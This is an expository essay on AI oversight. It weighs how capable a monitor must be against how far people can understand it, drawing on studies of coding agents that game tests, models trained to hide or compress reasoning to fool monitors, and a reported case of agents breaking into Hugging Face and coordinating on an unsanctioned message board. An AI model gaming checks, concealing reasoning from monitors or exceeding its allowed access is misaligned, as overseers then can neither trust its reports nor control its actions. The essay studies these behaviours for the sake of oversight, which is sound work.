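# Monitoring advanced AI: the tension between human interpretability and monitor capability

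## The two demands on a monitor, and the argument that they conflict

AI monitoring means watching an AI system, in testing or ordinary use, for signs that it is doing something its developers or users would object to. The monitor can be a fixed rule, a statistical classifier, another AI model or a person. It inspects the actions, written reasoning or internal computations of an AI model or agent, called the monitored system, and judges whether a specified property, such as cheating on a task, is present.

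People want a monitor to be capable enough to catch problems and simple enough to understand, since otherwise they have little basis for trusting it when it reports none. A smoke alarm easily meets both demands, but a monitor for advanced AI may not. If it is simple enough for a person to understand, it may be too simple to follow the system it watches, and if it can follow that system, it may be just as opaque.

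### What there is to look at

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, neural networks that take in text and continue it. A neural network is a very long sequence of multiplications and additions, governed by billions of numerical settings called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the output improves on whatever measure the developers have picked, so a full list of the weights explains little about what a model will do. While it processes an input, the model also produces long lists of numbers at each stage of the network, called activations. These hold the results of the model's computation so far, without labels to show what they represent.

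A language model on its own only returns text. To get work done with it, developers place it inside a harness, a hand-written program that passes the task to the model, carries out the actions the model requests (such as opening a file or running a command), adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again (Gui 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). The loop ends when a reply requests no further action. The model and harness together are called an agent, and the log of the whole exchange is called a transcript.

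Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares this text to activations because both are intermediate steps towards an answer, both show only part of the computation, and developers usually grade neither directly when training these models. A model that has learned to keep a bad intention out of its answers may therefore still write it in its chain of thought. The chain of thought has the advantage over activations of being mostly in ordinary language.

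### A coding agent that alters the tests

Programmers check their code with tests, short programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose a company gives a coding agent a program with a bug and a failing test, and tells it to fix the bug. The agent does not find a fix, so it changes the expected value in the test file to whatever the broken program produces and reports that all tests pass.

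Real agents do this. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a developer who complained that an AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file", and they built a set of tasks to count such conduct. They took existing programming problems and changed a test in each so that it contradicted the written description of the task. In one problem, the correct count of certain integers is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed 76% of the tasks in one set of realistic repairs to large programs, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of self-contained puzzles.

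Editing the tests was one of four methods that Zhong and colleagues found. The other three don't require changing a test file. Some agents wrote code that recognised the test's exact input and returned the expected answer for that input only. Others redefined "equals" inside the program so that every comparison came out true. Others had the program count how often the test had called it and give a different answer on the second call.

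### Four monitors for the same agent

The table compares four very different monitors the company could use on its agent. It shows whether a person can understand each monitor's mechanism (how it gets from what it inspects to a verdict) and its evidence (what the monitor can produce to support that verdict).

| Monitor | What it inspects | Mechanism understandable? | Evidence understandable? |
|---|---|---|---|
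| Keyword rule | Commands and file changes | Yes | Yes: the line that matched |
| Linear probe | Activations | The arithmetic, yes | No: a score from unlabelled numbers |
| Small language model | Chain of thought | No | Yes: a passage of reasoning |
| Copy of the agent | The whole transcript | No | Only while the person can follow the work |

The keyword rule raises an alarm whenever a command writes to a file with "test" in its name. A new employee could understand it in a minute and check any alarm by reading the line that triggered it. But the rule misses every cheat that doesn't edit the tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three of Anthropic's Claude models on impossible tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench* and recorded 55 cheats. In all 55, the agent made its own code fit the faulty test, and none left an edited test file behind.

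A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. A person can follow this arithmetic without knowing what any of the terms represent, so the "yes" in the table is true only in a weak sense.

The small language model is the opposite case. Nobody can explain how its weights turn a page of reasoning into a verdict, but it can point to the sentence in which the agent considers changing the expected value, and the person can read that sentence and decide.

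A copy of the agent matches the agent's ability by construction, and using one as the monitor is common. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, uses the company's GPT-5 Thinking model as its standard monitor, including for transcripts that GPT-5 Thinking produced. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a stronger monitor did better on coding tasks where the chain of thought contained a draft of the solution, because it could work out whether the draft was correct. If the agent alters a test, the copy's evidence is as easy to check as the keyword rule's, since anyone can open the file. If the agent makes a subtle change deep in a large program, the copy's verdict may depend on an analysis that a person cannot follow, and then the person can understand neither how the monitor works nor the evidence for its verdict.

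### Scoring a monitor

Two numbers describe how well a monitor separates cheating from honest work. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating runs that it flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest runs that it leaves alone. Guan and colleagues multiply them into a single score, which they call g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

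A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Ghosh illustrates the score with counts from several detectors, which he tried on the 55 cheats and on 202 honest runs. One detector was Claude Sonnet 5.5, the language model that had committed 47 of the cheats. It read the record of each run without the agent's chain of thought. Another detector applied fixed rules to a log that the agent could not edit, and a third searched for keywords.

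| Detector | Cheats flagged | Honest runs flagged | TPR | TNR | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fixed rules | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Keyword search | 13 of 55 | 10 of 202 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

The keyword search scores slightly lower than the coin. This is fair, since the search misses three in four cheats, but the coin would have flagged about a hundred honest runs, compared with ten for the search.

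Accuracy would have been a poor metric here, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 202 of the 257 runs, or 79%, and would score even higher on an agent that cheated less. TPR and TNR are each calculated from only one kind of run, so their product does not change merely because cheating becomes rarer. This lets Guan and colleagues compare monitors across models that misbehave at different rates. However, the product does not show what share of alarms are false, which matters in practice. If a monitor with both rates at 0.99, and therefore a score of 0.98, watches 100,000 runs of which 100 are cheats, it catches 99 of the cheats but also flags 999 honest runs, so about nine in ten alarms are false.

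### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

A chain of thought's usefulness to a monitor does not always match its faithfulness. Faithfulness is how far an explanation or written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the output. Monitorability is how accurately a given monitor can predict a specified property from what it observes.

Guan and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from monitorability with the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French under a monitor that can't read French. The reasoning contains everything the monitor needs, but the monitor can't use it. Replacing the monitor with one that reads French increases monitorability without changing the model. Monitorability therefore depends on both the system and the monitor, and calling a model monitorable is meaningful only if the monitor and the property being monitored are specified.

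Reasoning can also be a poor explanation of what an agent did and still be enough for a monitor. The coding agent's reasoning might leave out most of what led it to the test file and give a flattering account of its motives, yet mention that the test will pass if the expected value changes. That remark is enough for a monitor that only has to detect whether the agent tampered with the test. Guan and colleagues show two real cases from an impossible coding task. In one, the model writes about tricking the check and calls its own idea "arguably cheating". In the other, it hacks the tests with no hint of this in its reasoning.

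### Too much to read, or too hard to judge

Having a person review everything an agent does can fail for two separate reasons. There may be too much to review, or each item may be too hard to assess.

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI whose work they could not evaluate unaided. Discussions of it tend to picture a very powerful system whose actions have subtle properties that no human can grasp. Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, regards a different case as more central, in which a person could eventually understand any one of the AI's actions, but there are far too many to review this thoroughly. The project then has to budget human effort per action, and that budget determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can notice. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to establish that one of the coding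 agent's repairs is honest, and the agent makes 500 repairs a day. Full review would take 1,000 hours for each day's repairs. If the engineers spend five minutes on each repair, they will notice an altered test but will probably miss a redefined "equals". Shlegeris grants that the distinction between the two cases disappears at the extreme, where checking one action would take more resources than the whole project has.

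Investigators ran into both problems at once in the summer of 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were never meant to have. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Reading the messages and files at a minute each would take nearly 1,170 hours. A quick reader would need about fifty hours to read a transcript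 of just one million tokens, or around 750,000 words, and more than thirty working years to read 1,300 of that length.

OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts with a keyword rule that searched for a single text pattern. The investigators then handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that doing the work without AI in the time available would have been "completely infeasible". Besides the volume of material, they found that individual messages and scraps of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. The thousand-odd pages the analysis agents produced were also often hard to follow, which made spot checks difficult. More reading time would have only partly helped with these problems.

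The argument that follows depends on how difficult the material is to review, not on how much of it there is. If amount were the only problem, a monitor no smarter than an ordinary reviewer, but faster and cheaper, would solve it, and people could check a random sample of its verdicts.

### The argument

It has three premises.

1. The capability premise: a monitor is reliable only if its ability is close to that of the system it watches.
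2. The simplicity premise: beyond some level of AI, nothing that people can understand has that ability.
3. The reliance premise: people are justified in relying on a monitor only if they can understand it or its evidence.

From these it follows that, beyond some level of AI, no monitor is both reliable and justifiably relied on.

Each premise has some support from people close to the subject. Zhong and colleagues conclude that harder tasks will need more capable monitors, because their own monitors missed many cheats in large programs. On simplicity, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that humans cannot read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also told reporters that the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.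 The European Union's AI Act is based on something like the reliance premise. It requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The same premise explains why Wijk and colleagues were uneasy about their own analysis agents. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

The conclusion follows only if "understand" is as broad in the simplicity premise as it is in the reliance premise. The reliance premise allows for a monitor with an opaque mechanism as long as people can understand its evidence, which is how the small language model in the table passes. If the simplicity premise covered only mechanisms, all three premises could be true while an able, opaque monitor with understandable evidence was both reliable and justifiably relied on, so the argument would be invalid.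 The simplicity premise must therefore be that, beyond some level, no monitor is able enough if people can understand either its mechanism or its evidence.

Let a(S) be the ability of the monitored system and a(M) that of the monitor, both measured on a single scale, which is a simplification. Let d be the largest shortfall in ability, relative to the system, that a reliable monitor can have, and let h be the highest ability that any understandable monitor can reach.

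- Capability: if M is reliable for S, then a(M) ≥ a(S) − d.
- Simplicity: if M is understandable, then a(M) ≤ h.
- Reliance: if people are justified in relying on M, then M is understandable.

If a(S) is greater than h + d, any monitor that is reliable for the system S has an ability above h. Such a monitor is therefore not understandable, so people are not justified in relying on it.

The level in the argument is therefore h + d, but the premises don't determine its value. It could be far above any system now in use, or below some of them. The conclusion also leaves open that monitoring could succeed above that level. Reliable monitors may exist for a system there, as may monitors that people can justifiably rely on for less capable systems, but no monitor will be both reliable for that system and one that people can justifiably rely on for it.

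## How capable a monitor has to be

The level h + d depends heavily on d, which is how much less capable a monitor can be than the system it watches and still be reliable. If d is large, h + d may be well above the capability of any system now in use. If d is close to zero, the conflict starts almost as soon as systems outgrow what people can understand. The case for a small d draws on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals, and on more recent work on training AI.

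### What a regulator needs

A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcomes within bounds, as a thermostat does for a room. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, which limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. Suppose that a system faces twelve possible disturbances, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Two disturbances can then lead to the same outcome only if the regulator responds to them differently. With three responses, at most three disturbances can share an outcome, so at least four outcomes remain possible. The regulator needs twelve responses to hold the system to a single outcome.

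Conant and Ashby's theorem, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), states that a good regulator must represent the system it regulates. *Law of Regulatory Models*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, describes the theorem as a stronger version of requisite variety, which requires only that the regulator have enough responses to the system.

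The theorem concerns events in the system (S), events in the regulator (R) and the outcomes (Z) that S and R jointly determine. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more scattered. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower entropy. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from S to R, so it has exactly one response to each event in the system.

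To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to an event in a way that leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes responds to the same event in a way that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other can make the frequencies of z₁ and z₂ more unequal, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to the same event must therefore lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them leaves the entropy unchanged and gives a mapping from events to responses.

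This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. A "model" here is any rule that assigns one response to each event in the system, even if it assigns the same response to millions of different events. Conant and Ashby also allow that regulators that aren't models may do equally well, though they will be unnecessarily complex. Because entropy measures only how much outcomes vary, an airport where every landing failed in the same way would count as perfectly regulated.

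### Detecting one property

A smoke detector works without a model of combustion because most house fires give off particles that clean air lacks. It can't predict where a fire will spread or tell burning oil from burning wood, but it only has to sort the air into two classes. Requisite variety applies to firefighters, because they have to match their response to the fire. Water puts out burning wood but makes an oil fire worse.

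The theorem sets no minimum on a monitor's ability beyond telling apart events that need different responses. For the coding agent that alters its tests, a monitor could use a rule that blocks any change to a test file and allows everything else. The rule maps the agent's enormous number of possible actions to two responses, "block" and "allow". If the outcome of interest is whether the test file stays intact, the rule is an optimal regulator and counts as a model of the agent in Conant and Ashby's sense. So does a rule that blocks every action.

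How capable a monitor has to be depends on the property it is looking for. It can recognise an edited test file from the file's name alone, but it has to understand some code to recognise that an agent has redefined "equals". A simple detector is enough when the property always leaves a recognisable trace, as fire leaves smoke. Such a detector can fail because some cases leave no trace it can recognise, or because the system, unlike a fire, learns not to leave one.

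### Knowing what the system knows

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has given a stronger reason to think that overseers must keep up with the systems they oversee. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which an overseer scores the system's actions and training adjusts the system towards whatever scores well. He uses the term "informed oversight" for the problem of equipping the overseer to score those actions properly.

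The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An agent A produces an action y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y), but B really wants U(y) to be high. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict the errors in B(y), then A serves B's real aims best by pursuing the reward. According to the entry, this condition is hard to meet even if B is smarter than A.

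In Christiano's early example, an overseer wants original art but can't tell it from plagiarism. The agent only has to know one obscure picture to copy, while the overseer would have to rule out every picture the agent might have seen. Being smarter doesn't help an overseer who has never seen the original. Seeing everything the agent sees isn't enough either, because an overseer of an agent that defends a computer network could watch all the same traffic and still not understand what the agent has recognised in it.

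In later exchanges Christiano narrowed the requirement, saying that the overseer has to share the system's factual knowledge but doesn't have to understand everything the system does. For example, linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

The argument is strongest where the overseer's scores train the system, because training will then tend to find and reward ways to exploit the overseer's mistakes. A monitor whose verdicts never affect training can also have blind spots, but training doesn't push the system towards them. Even then, judging a property such as originality may depend on a fact that only the system has, and greater general ability won't give the monitor that fact.

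### Misreading the system and misjudging the property

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, distinguish two ways a monitor that reads a chain of thought can go wrong. They assume that the property being monitored depends only on the prompt and the final output. This is true of whether code bypasses its tests, for example, but their result may not cover properties of the computation itself, such as whether a model is aware that it is being tested.

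Let π(O | X, Z) be the probability that the system follows its reasoning with output O, and let g(Y | X, O) be the verdict of a perfect judge who sees that output. The best possible monitor that sees X and Z would consider every output the system might write next and average the perfect judge's verdicts, weighted by how probable each output is:

m\*(Y | X, Z) = Σ π(O | X, Z) × g(Y | X, O), summed over all outputs O

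A real monitor has to make do with its own prediction q of what the system will write and its own judgement v of whether an output has the property:

m(Y | X, Z) = Σ q(O | X, Z) × v(Y | X, O)

Anwar and colleagues measure both errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and r, KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p log(p/r), which is zero if p and r are identical and is in nats if the logarithm is natural. The information gap is the average divergence of q from π, which is large if the monitor misreads the system. The elicitation error is the average divergence of v from g, which is large if the monitor misjudges the property.

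The limit on the monitor's shortfall follows in three steps.

1. On any one case, the real monitor loses at most Σ |m\* − m| in accuracy compared with the ideal one, where the sum runs over the possible values of Y.
2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2 × KL(m\* ‖ m)). Averaged over cases, the lost accuracy is therefore at most √(2ε), where ε is the average divergence between the two monitors' verdicts.
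3. For outputs and verdicts taken together, the divergence equals the information gap plus the elicitation error. Ignoring the outputs and keeping only the verdicts can't increase it, so ε is at most the sum of the two errors.

Together these give:

lost accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

Suppose the information gap is 0.02 nats and the elicitation error is 0.06 nats. The bound on the loss is √(2 × 0.08) = 0.40. If the ideal monitor is right 95% of the time, this guarantees only that the real one is right at least 55% of the time. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.05, the gap and the error would have to total at most 0.00125 nats.

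Most monitors with these errors would do far better than the bound. If a monitor estimates a 74% chance of cheating wherever the ideal monitor estimates 90%, ε is about 0.08, but the two always give the same verdict, so the real monitor loses nothing. A monitor can still reach the bound if it estimates just under 50% wherever the ideal one estimates 70%. In that case ε is again about 0.08, but the monitor gives the wrong verdict in 70% of cases instead of 30%, which is the full loss of 0.40.

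The third step loosens the bound further, because the information gap counts every mistake in predicting the output, including mistakes unrelated to the property. Suppose the agent's reasoning determines which of eight honest repairs it will write, but the monitor treats all eight as equally likely. Its information gap is log 8, or about 2.08 nats, so the bound on lost accuracy is 2.04, which is uninformative because accuracy can't fall by more than 1. The monitor's actual loss of accuracy is zero, because all eight repairs are honest.

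The result shows that a monitor with small errors must do nearly as well as the ideal one. It doesn't establish the capability premise, because it leaves open whether a monitor with large errors could also do well. A smoke detector, for example, would have a vast information gap in predicting the course of a fire, but it can still detect one.

### The system as its own monitor

The system itself is a predictor that is certain to have no information gap, so if q is the same as π, only the elicitation error remains. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain why Stickland and Korbak (2025) found that a model trained to write its reasoning in a hidden code was the best monitor of that reasoning.

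The surest way to avoid misreading a system is to monitor it with a copy of itself, but the copy is exactly as opaque to people as the original. If a simple rule can recognise the property of interest in the output, a company could reduce this problem by using the copy only to predict. It could have the copy continue from the agent's reasoning a hundred times, then apply the rule to count how often the test file changes. People still couldn't explain the predictions, but they would understand the rule and could inspect the hundred outputs.

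A monitor can also misread a system that is less capable than itself. Anwar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, while rewarding it for convincing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen monitor that its reasoning would lead to a wrong answer. The smaller model learned to leave steps out of its written reasoning and do them internally. The monitor rejected almost all of this reasoning, but the smaller model still solved nearly 60% of the equations. The monitor lacked knowledge of how this particular model behaved. Greater general ability could help it gain that knowledge, but so could adapting it to samples of the system's own prompts, reasoning and outputs, as Anwar and colleagues suggest. This adaptation could in principle help a weaker monitor too.

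Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which aren't yet good at encoding their reasoning. Greater monitor capacity reduces this error, and more computation per verdict or better instructions can too. No monitor, however capable, can make up for missing evidence. If a property is present in half of all cases and the prompt doesn't help predict it, they calculate that the chain of thought must supply at least 0.12 bits of information about it for a monitor to be right 70% of the time. The minimum rises to 0.53 bits for 90% accuracy and 0.92 bits for 99%.

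### A weaker monitor that worked

The best-known evidence against the capability premise comes from OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor a much stronger agent during its training. The agent belonged to the same family as the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini and was better than o3-mini at hard reasoning tasks.

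During training, the agent found two ways to pass coding tasks without doing them, and both spread to nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other triggered an error that made the testing software skip them. Baker and colleagues compared a GPT-4o monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs with one that also saw its chain of thought.

| What GPT-4o saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall true positive rate | Alarms that matched either trick |
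|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates how often the alarms were justified, because the monitors were checking for any misbehaviour and some of the remaining alarms were for other cheats.

The chain of thought helped a lot even though the actions already contained the cheat. An ideal monitor that sees the output is always at least as accurate as an ideal monitor that sees only the reasoning before it. But Anwar and colleagues point out that a monitor of limited ability can use only the information it can extract, and reasoning can make that information easier to extract. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent wrote that a real solution would be hard and that it could make a checking function always return "true". A monitor that reads this doesn't have to work out what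 the altered function does.

The 95% covers only these two tricks, because they were the only cheats for which Baker and colleagues had reliable labels. A simple text search could find both once people knew what to look for. GPT-4o also caught subtler cheats. In some, the agent decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, and in others it wrote its own version of a software library to replace the functions that checked its work. Nobody knows how many of these subtler cheats the monitor missed, although the researchers say informally that they found few. They also observed that the cheats became more complex and harder to detect with further training.

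The monitor's capability mattered here mainly for detecting new kinds of cheating. GPT-4o flagged the skipped tests before the human researchers noticed them, and it flagged the early exits at about the same time as they did. Once these cheats were known, a text search could have caught either one.

### Stronger monitors that failed

A monitor with much more general ability than the system it checks can still do poorly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They gave DeepSeek-14B, a fairly small open-weight reasoning model, pieces of code and asked whether each had a security flaw and whether an attacker could exploit it. A jury of three OpenAI models, the strongest of them GPT-5.4, then graded 59 of DeepSeek's analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code,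 the reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer.

The jury's grade matched the human label 42% of the time, while a monitor that called every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The jury also scored below such a monitor on analyses by two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B. Across all three models, it identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. When Li and colleagues required the jurors to quote code in support of each condition for a flaw, the jury instead called almost no analyses correct.

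One of its mistakes concerned how a program copies text. The jury unanimously accepted an analysis in which null characters (which mark the end of a string) could make the program underestimate a string's length and then write past the end of the memory it had set aside. In fact, the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the memory was sufficient.

This looks like what Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error. The jurors could see the system's answer, so they didn't have to predict it, but they still misjudged whether it was right. GPT-5.4 is surely more capable overall than DeepSeek-14B, but judging the analysis required expertise in the security of that particular code. A weak system can write a plausible answer to a question that is hard for a much stronger monitor.

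The human labels were uncertain, which makes the jury's failure somewhat less stark. Two people who judged the DeepSeek-14B analyses had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's kappa with either person was only about 0.15. On the easier question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored above the baseline, but not by a statistically significant margin.

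Li and colleagues' second study had the opposite result. They gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions in several versions, one of which included a claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. The model chose that wrong answer 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the hint. GPT-5.4, given the correct answers, then sorted 22 cases by whether the hint had swayed the model, as it had in half of them, and made no errors. The task didn't require a capable monitor, because a rule based only on the final answer did just as well.

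The researchers also ran seven tests to find where in the network the hint had its effect. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it and checked whether this restored the preference for the right answer. A broad scan seemed to find suitable places, but stricter tests did not confirm them. These methods may have missed a compact mechanism. A trivial monitor was perfect on these cases even though nobody could explain how the hint changed the answer. However, the monitor's rule needs the correct answers, which people often don't have for the tasks they give to AI.

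*No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) compares five monitor models on two kinds of agent task and examines whether a better procedure can make up for a weaker monitor. It covers five strategies, including questioning the agent and having models debate whether it misbehaved. GPT-5 did well by judging the agent's work directly. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 under "blind" debate, in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the agent's transcript. AUC is the probability that a monitor rates a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a gain of 0.31 is very large. The still weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less under every strategy. A good procedure can thus make up for some lack of ability, but it seems to work well only if the monitor has a minimum level of ability.

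Blind debate also had the highest average score across the five models. On tasks where agents cheated, the agent's reasoning sometimes misled the judges. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that reading the agent's reasoning helped GPT-4o a great deal. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's agent wrote openly about its cheating. Reasoning that presents a cheat as a sensible solution could mislead a monitor that can't check the claim.

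### Which properties need near-equal ability

The capability premise is false in general, but at least roughly true for some properties. The table sorts the main examples by what a monitor has to do to recognise them. The entries for a new cheat with no written plan and for copied work are inferences from the arguments above, because none of these experiments measured the ability needed to recognise either one.

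| Property | What the monitor must do | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected file | Check a log | A fixed rule is enough |
| The agent used a known trick to skip tests | Search for the trick | A fixed rule, once someone has found the trick |
| A planted hint changed the answer | Compare the answer with the correct one | A fixed rule, if the correct answer is available |
| The agent wrote down a plan to cheat | Understand the plan | Can be well below the agent's |
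| The code contains a new kind of cheat, with no written plan | Work out what the code does | Probably close to the agent's in programming |
| A security analysis is wrong | Redo the analysis, or test its claim | Enough for the task, possibly more than the system has |
| The work is copied, or the reasoning is in a private code | Know what the system knows | The system's own knowledge, or a copy of the system |

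The value of d in the argument depends on the property and on the evidence the monitor sees. For an edited file, d is so large that the premise rules out nothing. For a new cheat that the agent never mentions, d may be close to zero. For the security analyses, it may even be negative, since a jury more capable than the system still failed. That study isn't conclusive, however, because a specialist monitor with less general ability might have succeeded.

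The same misconduct can also become harder to detect. An agent that stops writing down its plans can go on cheating the same way, but its monitor has to find the cheat in the code. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o missed 40% of the instances of two tricks when it monitored without the chain of thought, though a text search could have found them.

A monitor can sometimes be less capable if it can run a practical test, because checking a result can be easier than producing it. For example, a monitor can try to exploit a suspected security flaw to find out whether it is real. Li and colleagues regard such tests as essential once monitors may be better than people. People can't certify such a monitor by its agreement with human labels, because the human might be wrong when the two disagree.

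According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), AI developers often run cheap monitors on most of their agents' activity and keep stronger ones for riskier activity, because running the best monitor on everything would be very expensive. The paper warns that the criteria for sorting this activity may send high-risk work to a weak monitor by mistake. A cheap monitor can sort activity reliably only if the risk shows in something simple, such as which files or systems the agent can reach. If the danger is a subtle flaw in routine code, recognising that the code needs a stronger monitor may take as much ability as finding the flaw.

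## What a simple account of a complex system leaves out

When monitoring requires a capable monitor, the conflict depends on the simplicity premise, the claim that beyond some level of AI capability, no monitor people can understand is capable enough. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) offers what looks like a mathematical proof of a similar claim. Rao treats an explanation of a system as a simpler function that imitates it, and argues that the imitation must fail on some inputs.

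### Shorter programs and exact agreement

Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A list of a million zeros has a low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has a high one, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. For a function g, such as a system that turns prompts into answers, the definition is:

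K(g) = the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g(x) for every input x

Rao counts a function g as interpretable if K(g) is at most k, where k is how much a person can take in. No general method can calculate K, but any program for g gives an upper limit on K(g).

According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation g that is simpler than the model f by more than a fixed constant must differ from f on at least one input. If g always gave the same output as f, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so g could not be simpler than f.

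The theorem is correct, but it nearly restates the definition, and it does not show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. Suppose f reads a string of 20 binary digits and returns 0 on all of the 1,048,576 possible strings except 1,000 picked at random, for which it returns 1. Specifying the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits. A program that always returns 0 takes only a few bits and agrees with f on 99.9% of the strings.

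Whether that is good enough depends on which inputs the short program gets wrong. If f returns 1 when an agent cheats, a monitor that uses the short program will never raise an alarm.

### Inputs that never occur

Rao distinguishes an explanation's worst-case error, which is its largest mistake on any input, from its average error, which weights each mistake by how often the input occurs. One of his lemmas states that both are above zero for every explanation simpler than the model. The theorem above proves this for worst-case error, but the proof for average error fails if some inputs never occur.

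In that part of the proof, Rao replaces f with a function f′ that matches f on every input that occurs and does something simple on the rest. A short explanation can match f′ everywhere. Rao argues that this contradicts the complexity of f, because f′ plus some corrections would describe f more briefly than its shortest description. But the corrections have to specify what f does on all the inputs that never occur, and they may be very long. So f′ can have a short program even if every program for f is long.

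A simple explanation of a complicated function f can have an average error of zero. If only one input ever occurs, and f answers "yes" to it, a program that always returns "yes" is never wrong, however complicated f is on other inputs. When every input has some chance of occurring, a simpler explanation has an average error above zero, but the error can be tiny. If errors range from 0 to 1 and the explanation fails only on an input with a probability of one in a billion, its average error is at most one in a billion.

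Language models accept far more inputs than anyone will ever give them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Rao's results don't rule out a fairly simple account that is right about every prompt users actually send. Such an account would be less reassuring if people began to use the system for something new, or if an attacker looked for prompts the account got wrong.

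### The claimed trilemma

Rao's broadest claim is that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error at once. He concludes that governments have to limit the complexity of the systems they permit, tolerate errors in explanations, or accept systems that people can't understand. He suggests that the transparency article of the EU's AI Act may require a contradiction, because it calls for interpretable output from systems that must also be accurate.

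The trilemma would follow if the smallest achievable error grew as models became more complex. Rao's theorems don't show this. His bound on the error of any explanation simpler than the model is:

worst-case error ≥ the smallest distance between any output f(x) and a different possible output

The bound doesn't include the complexity of the model f. If the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", and the distance between them is 1, the bound is 1 whether the model is slightly too complex to understand or a billion times more complex than that. If outputs can vary continuously, two different outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the bound shrinks to zero. The bound also covers only the worst case, so an explanation that fails on one prompt out of 10⁵⁰⁰ counts the same as one that fails on half of them.

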